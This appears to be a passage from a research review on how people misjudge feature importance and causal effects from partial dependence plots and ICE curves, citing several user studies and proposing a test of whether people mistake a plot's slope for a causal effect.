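Some of the mistakes about importance are also more reasonable than they look from the figures, because Greenwell and colleagues' importance score is likewise based on how much a curve varies. A steep curve shows that the prediction responds strongly to changes in the feature, but not how much the applicant's actual value contributed to the current score, which is what people were asked. An applicant with an average payment record may gain or lose nothing from it, even if the curve is steep.

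The study did not include PDPs, but a PDP looks just like an ICE curve, so people may well judge importance from its slope too. They would probably make the reverse of the mistake about other applicants, by applying the average curve to one person whose own curve is quite different. Goldstein and colleagues warn that a flat PDP can wrongly suggest that a feature doesn't matter, but no published study seems to have measured how often people draw this conclusion.

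Making PDPs simpler may not help. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023), a study of 200 people, found that participants were most likely to read too much into the explanations they understood best, and tended to be overconfident when they did. The four kinds of explanation tested did not include PDPs, but the apparent simplicity of PDPs could create the same problem.

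There is even less evidence on whether people mistake a PDP's slope for a causal effect. The closest example comes from interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a guide to designing explanations for ordinary users. One participant said that a list of important features for a health prediction would let you "target the biggest factors". *EUCA* calls this a causal illusion and recommends warning users about it. A single remark about a different kind of explanation can't show how common the mistake is with PDPs. Researchers could easily test this directly by showing people a PDP of predicted blood pressure against exercise, then asking how much an extra hour of exercise would change the prediction and how much it would change a patient's real blood pressure. The second question should include "Cannot tell from this plot" as a possible answer.
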